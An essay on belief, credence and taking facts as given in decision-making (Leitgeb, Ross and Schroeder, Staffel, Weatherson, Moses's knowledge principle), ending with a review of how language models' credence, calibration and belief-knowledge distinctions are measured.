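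With fewer premises, the theory can be too permissive for action. A planner with 68 independent premises at 0.99 may believe all of them together, because the probability that all are true is about 0.505. With 69 premises, that probability falls just below a half, and she may not. Hardly anyone should commit to an expensive wedding on a premise that is barely more likely than not. A version of the theory that requires more stability, for example that the credence stay above 0.9, would let her believe only 10 such premises together.

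What an agent may believe also depends on how it divides up the possibilities. If the lottery holder distinguishes only between his ticket winning and losing, his credence that it will lose is 0.999. "It will lose" is then stable, and he may believe it. If he instead lists all 1,000 possible winners, he may not believe it, although he has learned nothing and his credence that his ticket will lose hasn't changed. Leitgeb accepts that belief is relative to a division of the possibilities. This relativity prevents the holder from collecting a separate belief about each ticket and combining them, because combining them requires the finer division, under which he has none of those beliefs. But his credences don't determine which division he should use, so he needs some other way to decide whether he may treat it as settled that his ticket will lose.

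## Taking a fact as given to simplify a decision

The wedding planner wouldn't need a rule for rounding up her credences if she could keep every doubt in her calculation. She can't, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. One premise that might be false gives her two possible states to consider, two such premises give her four, and each further one doubles the total. Suppose she has a computer that evaluates a million states a second:

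| Premises left open | Possible states | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | almost none |
| 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Doubts are easier to handle when they are independent. If a late florist would cost her £200 whatever else happened, she could work out the expected cost separately and add it to the total. But doubts often interact. A late caterer might matter only if the hall closes early, and then she has to consider the combinations. Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* cites a result by the computer scientist Gregory Cooper that calculating probabilities is "NP-hard" in general, which means roughly that no known method is quick for every problem of this kind.

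In an example from Ross and Schroeder, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop where he needs it to, and then he will also pay a $5 fine. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the express. He could also allow for a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and make him pay twice. He would then have four possible states to consider instead of two, the expected costs would be $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he would still take the express. He would also still be ignoring the chance that the fare has gone up or that someone will rob him on the way.

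Savage accepted that people have to enter some uncertain outcomes in their decision tables as though they were certain, but it is hard to say which ones.

### Belief as a default

Ross and Schroeder say that an agent treats a proposition as true when it evaluates its options by the same procedure it would use if it assumed the proposition was true. When he uses the small table, Renzo treats it as true that the scanner will accept his ticket. When he uses the larger table, he only *acts as if* it will. He chooses what would be best if the scanner worked, but his calculation includes the possibility that it won't.

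An agent can't always reason about whether to use this shortcut before using it. If that reasoning also uses the shortcut, the agent must first reason about whether to use it there, and so on without end. If it doesn't, the agent has to consider every possibility, which is the task it was trying to avoid. So at least some of the time, an agent must treat uncertain propositions as true automatically. But this tendency would be dangerous if nothing could override it. Ross and Schroeder therefore propose that believing a proposition consists at least partly in a *default* disposition to treat it as true, which gives way when the harm a mistake could do is salient.

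In their main example, Hannah has put three sandwiches in the fridge and told Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna one in the middle and the almond butter one on the right. When a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. When her nephew comes instead, she gives him tuna. He would slightly prefer almond butter, but peanuts could kill him, and Sarah can't tell the two nut butters apart by looking.

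Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases, and so is the credence it supports. She can also keep her belief, since all she has to do is override it while she serves her nephew. Even so, the stakes can affect whether she *knows* that the sandwich contains almond butter, by the following argument:

1. To know a proposition, an agent must be justified in believing it occurrently, which means having the belief at work in its present thinking.
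2. A belief that is at work disposes the agent to treat the proposition as true in the decision it faces.
3. The agent is justified in having the belief at work only if it may treat the proposition as true in that decision.
4. When Sarah serves her nephew, she may not treat it as true that the sandwich on the right contains almond butter.
5. So at that moment she doesn't know that it does.

This explains pragmatic encroachment on knowledge without implying that the stakes change how confident an agent should be. Someone who thinks Brown's surgeon still knows which kidney is diseased can reject the first step. Perhaps knowledge requires only a justified stored belief, whether or not the agent may rely on it now.

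### Whether credence and preference could do the job

A simpler explanation would be that Sarah stops believing when her nephew arrives. On this view, someone believes a proposition when their credence in it is high enough that it is rational to act as if it were true in the choices at hand. The credence required varies with those choices, which it doesn't on the threshold view. Ross and Schroeder attribute views of this kind to Dorit Ganson, to Fantl and McGrath (on a natural reading), and to Weatherson's earlier work. If a view of this kind were right, belief wouldn't need to be a state of mind separate from credence.

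One objection is that an agent can have the credence without the disposition. A more anxious Renzo might put the scanner in every table he draws up, however sure he was that it would work. Ross and Schroeder also imagine Quirin, who treats propositions as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999 but as merely very probable when it is higher. If a high enough credence counts as belief, then Quirin believes the propositions he is surest of, though he is never disposed to take them as given.

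Other objections come from ordinary assumptions about belief:

- *People with false beliefs are wrong.* But a person with a credence of 0.99 in something false can fairly say that she took no stand on it and left room for the other possibility.
- *Belief requires evidence.* Hardly anybody's choices depend on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was ever twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. It is therefore rational to act as if it was, even with a credence of zero, so the definition implies that people believe it.
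- *People shouldn't hold a few closely related beliefs that contradict each other.* Weatherson's earlier theory dealt with the moustache by requiring a credence above 0.5. But then someone could believe that the number of hairs in the left half of the moustache isn't divisible by three, that the number in the right half isn't either, and that at least one of them is, with a credence of two-thirds in each claim.

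Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, accepts the first two objections and changes his theory. He now thinks that an agent believes a proposition only if there is some possible decision in which it would be disposed to take the proposition as given. For example, Sully, a baseball fan, knows that the Red Sox won the World Series in 2004. He can have a bet that pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, or one that pays $60 if the 2004 champions win this year. He sees at once that the second bet can't do worse. His friend Mack also chooses the second bet, but only after deciding that 2004 was very probably the right year, so unlike Sully he doesn't take the date as given. Nobody would ignore the possibility that a die will land on five or six, so a credence of two-thirds that it won't isn't belief. The new condition also explains why false beliefs are mistakes, since an agent that takes something false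 as given leaves the actual situation out of its decision table.

A choice between two tins of chickpeas shows another weakness of the earlier theory. Suppose each tin has a 0.999 probability of being in date, and a tin is worth 10 if it is in date and nothing if it has expired. Each tin has an expected value of 9.99. If the shopper assumes that the first is in date, its value rises to 10 and it becomes the better choice. Because the assumption changes his preferences, the earlier theory implied that he doesn't believe the first tin is in date. Weatherson now replies that the shopper is only asking which tin to take, and either tin is a good answer to that question, even though he isn't asking which has the highest expected utility.

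He rejects one further assumption, which Ross and Schroeder call Stability. They think that a fully rational agent doesn't gain or lose a belief merely because of a change in its preferences, or in its credences about irrelevant matters. Suppose someone offers Stella a penny if steel is stronger than Styrofoam, on condition that she dies if it isn't. She refuses. It is hard to accept that the offer makes her stop believing that steel is stronger. Weatherson argues that the alternative is even harder to accept, because these claims can't all be true:

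1. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.
2. She believes that if it is, taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing.
3. If she believes both of these things and considers the matter, she believes that taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing.
4. She prefers a penny to nothing.
5. If she has that preference and believes that the bet will win her a penny at no cost, she takes it.
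6. She doesn't take the bet.

The second, fourth and sixth claims follow from the description of the case. Since Ross and Schroeder accept the first, they must say either that Stella fails to draw an obvious conclusion or that she turns down something she wants and believes she could get without losing anything. Weatherson therefore rejects the first claim.

Ross and Schroeder could reply that the third and fifth claims describe what beliefs do when they are active, and that Stella has overridden hers. That seems a fair answer, although it leaves her with a belief that has no influence on the decision it is about. Much of the remaining dispute is over which state to call "belief". Both sides agree that, while she considers the bet, Stella doesn't take it as given that steel is stronger, and both can allow that she will take it as given again afterwards without any new evidence.

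### The cost of switching back and forth

An agent that takes a fact as given for one decision may need the doubt back for the next. If it had raised its credence to 1 by ordinary updating, no further evidence could lower it again. John Harsanyi and, later, Roger Clarke proposed that the agent instead keeps a permanent set of background credences and derives temporary ones from them for each decision. For an agent that takes *p* as given,

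P_temporary(*H*) = P_background(*H* | *p*)

Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalisation, because it uses the formula for learning *p* even though the agent has learned nothing. The agent can always recover its doubts by returning to the background credences. Staffel raises a puzzle about the effort this takes.

In her example, a tennis match is going to be in New York, Boston or Los Angeles, and someone wants to know how likely rain is:

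| | New York | Boston | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the match is there | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Chance of rain there | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The full calculation gives 0.772. If she takes it as given that the match won't be in Los Angeles, the other two credences rise to 0.5 each, and she can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is nearly right and much easier to work out. But she also has to adjust every other relevant credence, and when many propositions are connected, the adjustments can take more work than the shortcut saves. If the purpose of outright belief is to simplify reasoning, it would be strange for belief to depend on such a demanding procedure.

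Psychological experiments also suggest that people don't update in this way even when they learn something. They tend to underestimate the effect of new evidence, and they judge probabilities differently depending on whether they learn that something is true or only suppose it. An agent could avoid the work of updating by storing a conditional credence for every situation it might face, but no human could remember them all.

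Staffel therefore denies that people manage their beliefs by pseudo-conditionalisation, and also that they should, even as an ideal. She compares the requirement to a university that lends students bicycles to cross the campus faster, then forbids them to ride faster than walking pace. A rule for using a tool can't be right if it prevents the tool from doing its job. Staffel thinks this also raises a difficulty for Leitgeb, who holds that beliefs simplify reasoning but admits that people can't realistically meet his theory's demands.

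Staffel argues convincingly against pseudo-conditionalisation as a procedure for people to follow, but her argument is weaker against using it as a standard for judging the procedures they do follow. We can measure how far a shortcut departs from the ideal result without asking anyone to calculate that result before every decision, and Staffel herself judges shortcuts by how far they depart from coherence.

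Her own example of an incoherent shortcut uses the following credences (the wedding details are added here). The planner is 0.96 confident that the hall is free and 0.87 confident that the caterer is available, and she takes it as given that the hall is free:

| | Original credence | After full adjustment | After rounding up only the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and caterer both available | 0.86 | 0.896 | 0.86 |
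| Only the hall available | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| Hall available | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Caterer available | 0.87 | 0.896 | 0.87 |

The last column takes almost no effort, but it is incoherent. Her credence that the hall is available is 1, while her credences in the two ways it could be available add up to only 0.96. A trader who exchanged $100 tickets with her at those prices could therefore make a guaranteed $4 from her. She could remove the incoherence by rounding every credence above 0.85 up to 1 and every credence below 0.15 down to 0, but she would then also take it as given that the caterer is available.

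Staffel argues that taking a fact as given is usually worth the errors it introduces. If an agent takes only very probable propositions as given, the adjustments it skips are small, and so are the errors. The exceptions are decisions in which a small probability matters a great deal, such as whether to buy travel insurance.

People may not have any background credences to recover. Staffel quotes Jonathan Weisberg's suggestion that people work out their confidence in a remembered fact when they recall it, partly from how easily it comes to mind. Someone asked for the capital of Iceland may remember "Reykjavik" but have no stored credence in it. When she stops taking the fact as given and goes back to doubting it, she has to construct a credence, which may differ from the one she would have had the day before.

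### Accepting what one doesn't believe

Agents can also decide to take something as given for a particular purpose, even if they think it is false. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance and associate it with Michael Bratman and L. J. Cohen. Belief, by contrast, mostly forms automatically, as Staffel notes, and nobody can decide to believe something because it would be convenient.

Suppose a woman is renovating her house, and her builder says the work will cost between £80,000 and £100,000. She thinks it will cost about £90,000. When she decides whether she can afford to do all of it this year, she assumes it will cost £100,000, because running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over. If a friend asks what the work will cost, she still says about £90,000. So she accepts the higher figure for her budget without believing it, and since knowledge requires belief,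 she doesn't know it either.

Fogal draws on Soter's account of how acceptance works. A belief automatically affects what a person notices, remembers and infers. Someone who accepts a proposition blocks some of these effects and reasons from what she has accepted instead. She can do this deliberately and for practical reasons. Soter compares it with controlling an emotion, since a frightened person usually can't decide to stop feeling afraid but can often keep the fear from determining what she does.

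Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, argues against the knowledge norm on the grounds that scientists can properly treat a theory's claims as reasons for action even if they believe the theory is false, as long as it is a good enough approximation for their purpose. For example, a physics teacher may use the textbook formula for a pendulum's period, which is exact only for vanishingly small swings. At 10 degrees to each side, the formula is wrong by about 0.2 per cent. That doesn't matter for a classroom demonstration, but a clock with that swing designed using the formula would lose nearly three minutes a day.

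If every premise in practical reasoning counts as a reason, the teacher and the woman with the builder both refute the rule that reasons must be known. A defender of the rule can reply, much as Beddor does, that each person's real reason is something she knows. The teacher knows that the formula is accurate enough for her purpose, and the woman knows that the work could cost £100,000. These are also the facts they would give if challenged. The reply is plausible, but neither reasons from those facts at every step. The teacher puts numbers into the formula, and the woman subtracts £100,000 from her savings.

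The knowledge norm therefore seems better understood as governing what an agent relies on as a fact about the world. Acceptance is a different attitude, which should be judged by the purpose for which the agent adopts it. On this reading, the counterexamples don't refute the norm, but the norm covers less. An agent may take something as given without knowing it if the agent has a good enough reason to, and the norm applies at most to that reason.

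Weatherson is less willing to separate belief from acceptance. He uses simple supply-and-demand models to think about alcohol prices but not about the minimum wage, and he counts this as belief that changes with the question. He thinks much of what philosophers call acceptance is belief of this kind. That may be true of his economics, but it doesn't fit the woman with the builder, because even while doing her budget she would say that the work will probably cost less than £100,000.

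Gao also argues against the other half of the norm, because it can be unreasonable for a scientist to reason from a theory she knows to be true. The exact theory might take a week to apply when a rough one gives a good enough answer in a minute. This objection is less of a threat, at least to Hawthorne and Stanley's version of the norm, which permits people to use what they know but doesn't require them to. A scientist who spends a week applying the exact theory wastes her time, but her premises are still acceptable.

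### Knowing something and not being able to use it

An agent may also fail to take a known fact as given because the fact doesn't come to mind. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a woman trying to complete a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. She knows the word "dreamt", and if someone asked whether it was an English word ending in MT, she would say yes. But she leaves the entry blank, because the information isn't accessible to her for this task.

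To represent such a person, Elga and Rayo use an access table, which lists different conditions of choice and gives a separate set of credences for each:

| Condition | Credence that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the crossword with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the crossword without it in mind | Low |

Each set of credences is coherent by itself. Under their rule, the agent should maximise expected utility using the credences for its current condition. Her beliefs depend on the whole table, so the low credence in the second row doesn't mean that she lacks confidence in how to spell "dreamt".

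This is a problem for a decision theory that gives everything an agent knows a probability of 1. Such a theory implies that she should write in "dreamt" at once, just as a theory based on what Grace is in a position to know implies that Grace should pick up her keys. Under Elga and Rayo's rule, she isn't at fault for leaving the answer blank, because the rule uses only the information she can access.

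Thinking can change what an agent can reach, so Elga and Rayo treat it as one of the options. In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet on a complicated logical formula. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the formula is true. The formula is in fact a contradiction, but Watson would have to examine it piece by piece to see this. Suppose that at first he has a credence of 0.2 that it is true, that working it out would cost him £1 worth of effort, and that he is sure he would get the right answer:

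- Bet at once: 0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 5 = £15
- Think first: 0.2 × 95 − 1 = £18

So he should think first. His choice is like the one between deleting a dataset at once and checking the backup first, except that here the agent checks something it could work out for itself.

The example also shows how a default can fail. Sarah may know that her nephew has a peanut allergy, and would list it on a school form, but not think of it while she is making lunch. She then doesn't consider the danger of a mistake, and treats it as true that the sandwich on the right contains almond butter, although she has all the information she needs to stop herself.

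### What tells an agent to stop

An agent that takes things as given by default needs some way to recognise the decisions in which it shouldn't. Comparing expected utility with and without the doubt would give the right answer, but it requires the full calculation that the default was supposed to replace. Staffel makes this point about choosing which possibilities of error to ignore, and notes that the problem is closely related to the frame problem in artificial intelligence. The frame problem is, roughly, how a program can tell which facts matter to an action without going through all of them. Elga and Rayo also face the problem of when to rely on the default. If thinking is an option, then deciding whether to think takes thought, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. They admit that at some point an agent apparently has to settle on something without weighing the drawbacks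 of how it got there.

Their partial answer is that the theorist does the calculation, not Watson. His choice can maximise expected utility even if he never works out which option does. This is enough for judging his choice from the outside, but it doesn't explain how he could reliably choose that option.

Ross and Schroeder suggest judging the rules that produce beliefs instead of each use of a belief. A set of beliefs is rational only to the extent that it comes from rules that best balance saving effort and reaching good decisions. The agent doesn't have to calculate that balance each time, as long as it has suitable rules, such as a habit of paying attention to possible mistakes whenever a serious loss comes to mind.

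Such a habit takes little effort because the agent responds to the size of the loss without working out its probability. It will sometimes stop an agent unnecessarily. It will also miss cases like the quiz about Agincourt, where little is at stake but relying on memory gains nothing, and cases like Sarah's lapse over lunch, where the danger doesn't occur to the agent at all.

A more careful agent could test its premises one at a time, using the rule from the deletion case to compare the expected loss from each doubt with the effort of removing it. A plan with 100 premises would then need 100 short tests instead of a calculation with 10³⁰ states. But separate tests can miss problems that arise only when premises are combined. In the case of the two laws, the woman could safely take either law as given, but not both. To be sure of catching every such combination, she would have to consider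 all the possible sets of premises, and their number also doubles with each premise she adds.

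## What knowledge and credence mean for an AI system

Sarah can know about her nephew's allergy and still not think of it when she makes lunch. Computer scientists often define knowledge by the information an agent has, so such a lapse doesn't affect what Sarah knows. Under this definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one.

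*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are due to meet for a job interview. Shortly beforehand, each knows whether they will be on time, but not whether the other will. Both will be on time, but Alice can't tell this situation apart from one in which Bob is late. She is on time in both situations, so she knows that she will be on time, but she doesn't know whether Bob will be. She does know that Bob knows whether he will be late, because he knows this in both situations.

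*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) applies the definition to machines. A machine can't distinguish two situations if its *local state*, the information it can use to choose its actions, is the same in both. Even a light switch can know things in this sense. A switch that is off knows that the lamp is dark, but one that is on doesn't know that the lamp is lit if the bulb can burn out or anything else can fail.

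Knowledge of this kind guarantees truth, since the actual situation is always one of those the agent can't rule out. It doesn't require belief or grounds, but even a slight possibility of error rules it out. In the deletion case, suppose that in one possible history in a thousand, the backup is incomplete but the agent's memory holds the same data as when it is complete. Then the agent never knows from that data that the backup is complete, even when it is. If the designer's description of the system leaves that history out, the agent does know. What an agent knows therefore depends on which failures the designer counts as possible, much as certainty in Beddor's account depends on which possibilities are relevant.

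### Moses's principle

Moses uses this definition to prove the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, a theorem that resembles the "only if" half of the knowledge norm. According to the principle, if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must also know that the condition holds whenever it performs the action.

In one of his examples, four machines in a row each start with a number, and the first machine must print the largest of the four and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and it receives a message that the second machine's number is 100. Even if 100 is the largest, the first machine can't safely print it if it could have received the same message when the third machine's number was 150. But suppose the rule is that each machine, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the number it has just received. Then the same message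 guarantees that 100 is the largest, and the first machine can print it.

The theorem applies to what Moses calls conscious actions. An action is conscious if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it, so the term has nothing to do with awareness. The proof is short. Take a cash machine that is supposed to pay only customers with enough credit:

1. Suppose that on some occasion it pays Alice without knowing that she has credit.
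2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible situation in which its local state is the same and the customer has no credit.
3. Its local state determines whether it pays, so it pays in that situation too.
4. So credit isn't a necessary condition for payment in this system.

A machine that meets the bank's requirement must therefore refuse Alice whenever it can't reach the bank's records, however much money she has.

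The theorem resembles the knowledge norm, but no agent can break it, whereas the doctor breaks the norm when he uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. If the machine pays without knowing, it follows only that the machine doesn't always meet the bank's requirement. The theorem also doesn't show whether the requirement is sensible. A bank might do better with a machine that pays out small sums during a failure and occasionally loses money, but working that out takes probabilities and values, which the theorem doesn't include. Moses correctly suggests that a legal system that jails only guilty people needs judges who know that the accused is guilty. But real courts sometimes jail innocent people, so the theorem doesn't imply that their judges know.

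Moses proves that several agents who must act at the same moment need *common knowledge* of the condition for acting: they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. The task itself requires this higher-order knowledge, whatever the stakes.

For an agent built on a language model, the local state is roughly the text it is working from. If that text includes the report "backup complete", the agent knows that the backup is complete only if the report never appears in that setting when the backup is incomplete. This definition gives language models a kind of knowledge without referring to how confident they are. Such agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the text alone doesn't determine what they do, but the theorem still applies if we count the result of the random draw as part of the local state.

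### Four ways to measure a model's credence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These are probabilities of words, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, do the same for those that dissent, and ignore everything else:

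credence in *p* = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.54 to "yes" and other ways of assenting, 0.06 to "no" and other ways of dissenting, and 0.40 to evasive replies such as "I can't check that". Its credence is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9. A model that gave 0.009 to assent, 0.001 to dissent and 0.99 to evasion would also have a credence of 0.9. That may be right for credence, but it hides how often each model evades the question, which anyone relying on the model would want to know.

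Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*", so that one can still ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. Because the definition would give the wrong result for a model that could lie, they also restrict it to revealed belief.

The Minimal Assent Connection relies on token probabilities, which are one of four common measures:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What the number describes |
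|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probabilities the model assigns to an answer, or to "yes" and "no" | How likely the model is to produce those words |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | The figure the model writes |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question repeatedly and group the answers by meaning | How often the model gives the same answer |
| Internal probe | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations | The classifier's estimate that the answer is right |

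*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal built into a language model, but that users and other programs usually see only the text.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question without reasoning first, agreement across many samples should be close to the credence that Hofweber and colleagues define, because both reflect the same probabilities. The two can differ when the model reasons first, because its reasoning may vary between samples. A mistake that the model makes every time also gets the highest possible agreement score.

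A model's stated confidence matches other measures of its confidence less closely than they match each other. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with probes and with agreement across samples, and reports a pooled correlation of only 0.086, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Probes and agreement across samples matched each other moderately in most of the conditions tested.

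### How well the measures are calibrated

A measure is calibrated if 80 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They also report how well the measure ranks answers with the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

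Earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probability reached conflicting conclusions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, give a good explanation of why. They took five open models and four sets of questions, which makes 20 settings, and had each model give an answer and its confidence in that answer. They then kept the answers and stated figures fixed and varied only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The averages were:

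| | After the bare question | After the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Calibration error of token score | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Ranking by token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| Ranking by stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The calibration error hardly changes on average, because the token score is too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. The ranking also improves, so the longer prompt doesn't merely raise every score by the same amount. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the prompt clearly reverses which measure has the lower calibration error.

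Kim and Kang scored whole answers and didn't test the Minimal Assent Connection, but it probably has a similar weakness. Its definition specifies the question but not the text before it, which may run to thousands of words when an agent is in the middle of a task. If the agent's probability of "yes" depends heavily on how that text is phrased, the definition gives the agent a different credence for each phrasing. Stated confidence has problems too, since it barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones when Kim and Kang supplied the answers to the models.

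Probes are sometimes better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two on 3,020 forecasts. Stated confidence above 0.5 was too high. Forecasts at 0.93 were right 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44 per cent. The calibration error was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. Both ranked the forecasts about equally well (0.756 and 0.758), so on these questions the probe mainly corrected the scale. Adjusting the stated figures using past results could do the same. That wouldn't always be enough, because stated confidence can also rank forecasts poorly. Its ranking score fell to 0.587 on questions from Al Jazeera, which were outside the original set.

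*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar results, in which probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at ranking answers while stated confidence was near chance. It interprets this as a readout failure, meaning the model has the information internally but doesn't report it accurately when it writes a confidence figure.

That may be true, but a probe alone can't establish it. Researchers train probes on answers they have already marked right or wrong, so a good probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge. A person can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow knows nothing about it.

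The best evidence that stated confidence reflects something inside the model comes from work on how models produce it. Models appear to compute a confidence while they produce the answer and to store it near the answer, according to evidence described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. This stored confidence explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. That counts against the simplest possibility, set out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), that models just read the stated figure off the token probabilities.

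### Whether models have beliefs at all

All of this assumes that there is a credence to measure. Hofweber and colleagues give an argument that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. (Imagining is different, since nothing is wrong with imagining something false.)
2. The internal states of a model trained only on text are defective only if they make it worse at predicting text.
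3. So none of those states is a belief.

A model might develop an accurate picture of the world because this helps it predict text. But a simpler, inaccurate picture would serve the same purpose if it predicted the text better.

They think further training can change this. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train it to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire truth as one of their aims and can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues consider the objection that raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true. They reply in part that human perception raises a similar problem, since it may connect people only with how things appear. A harder problem is that raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. An internal state that exists because it produces answers raters like doesn't obviously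 aim at truth.

If a model does aim at truth, there is a standard argument that its credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose its credence is 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. To measure inaccuracy, take the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), square it, and add up the results. Now compare credences of 0.55 and 0.45:

| | If *p* is true | If *p* is false |
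|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not *p* is true, so a model that aims at accuracy has a reason to avoid the first. (The numbers are added here. James Joyce proved the general result in 1998.)

Hofweber and colleagues don't think Bayesian updating applies to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. This seems too strict, since they allow that people get evidence from what others tell them, and the text in a prompt looks a lot like testimony. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats prompt text as evidence and finds that models have high confidence when it includes information that answers the question and low confidence when it includes irrelevant information. Their confidence thus changes in the right direction, but this doesn't show that it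 changes by the right amount.

Others say that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view and contrasts it with one on which the system also needs an internal structure corresponding to what it believes, such as a sentence in a language of thought.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the predictive view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probability judgements, plain decisions, and decisions with specified thresholds, costs or betting odds. They fitted a statistical model with one hidden number for each case, and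 used some of the outputs to predict the others. If a language model had no consistent view of whether a patient was ill, no single number would predict all its answers about that patient.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered outputs correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which supports the idea that the number represents one degree of belief.

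This is good evidence that "credence" is a useful word for what these models do. It won't persuade anyone who thinks belief requires a particular internal structure, since a spreadsheet that calculated one risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, and based all its answers on that score, would easily pass the kidney test. A defender of the predictive view can reply that the spreadsheet fails everywhere else, while capable models remain predictable when the hidden-number model is fitted in two areas and tested in the third.

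Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models. The apparent conflict with the correlation of 0.086 may come from a difference in tasks. The models in their study estimated things like the chance that a patient has kidney disease, whereas most studies of stated confidence ask how likely the model's own answer is to be right. A model, like many people, could be good at the first task and poor at the second.

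It can also be unclear whose belief a test measures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while and then continued separate copies from the same point. The model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so it sometimes makes more sense to attribute a belief to one run of a model than to the model itself.

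Even if a model has beliefs, that isn't enough for knowledge. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already established, but lack knowledge because they can't reflect on those grounds. This is a high standard. A small child who reaches for an apple probably can't reflect on her grounds either, yet most people would say she knows the apple is there. If reliable true belief is enough for knowledge, some models may know a great deal.

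### Telling knowledge from belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether models can distinguish knowledge from belief when they reason about people. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, based on 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In one task, a user says "I believe that *X*" and asks "Do I believe that *X*?" The answer is always yes, but models often failed to answer yes when *X* was false.

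The published version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release, gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 and for GPT-4o and later ones:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
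| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy for a third person's false belief | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at spotting false statements and at reporting what someone else believes. They were hardly better at acknowledging that the user held a false belief, and tended to correct the user instead.

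Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a likely reason. They gave the first-person task to ten open models with 18 different expressions in place of "I believe". With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false statements. This reversal makes more sense if the models were answering a different question, whether *X* is true, than if they simply didn't understand belief.

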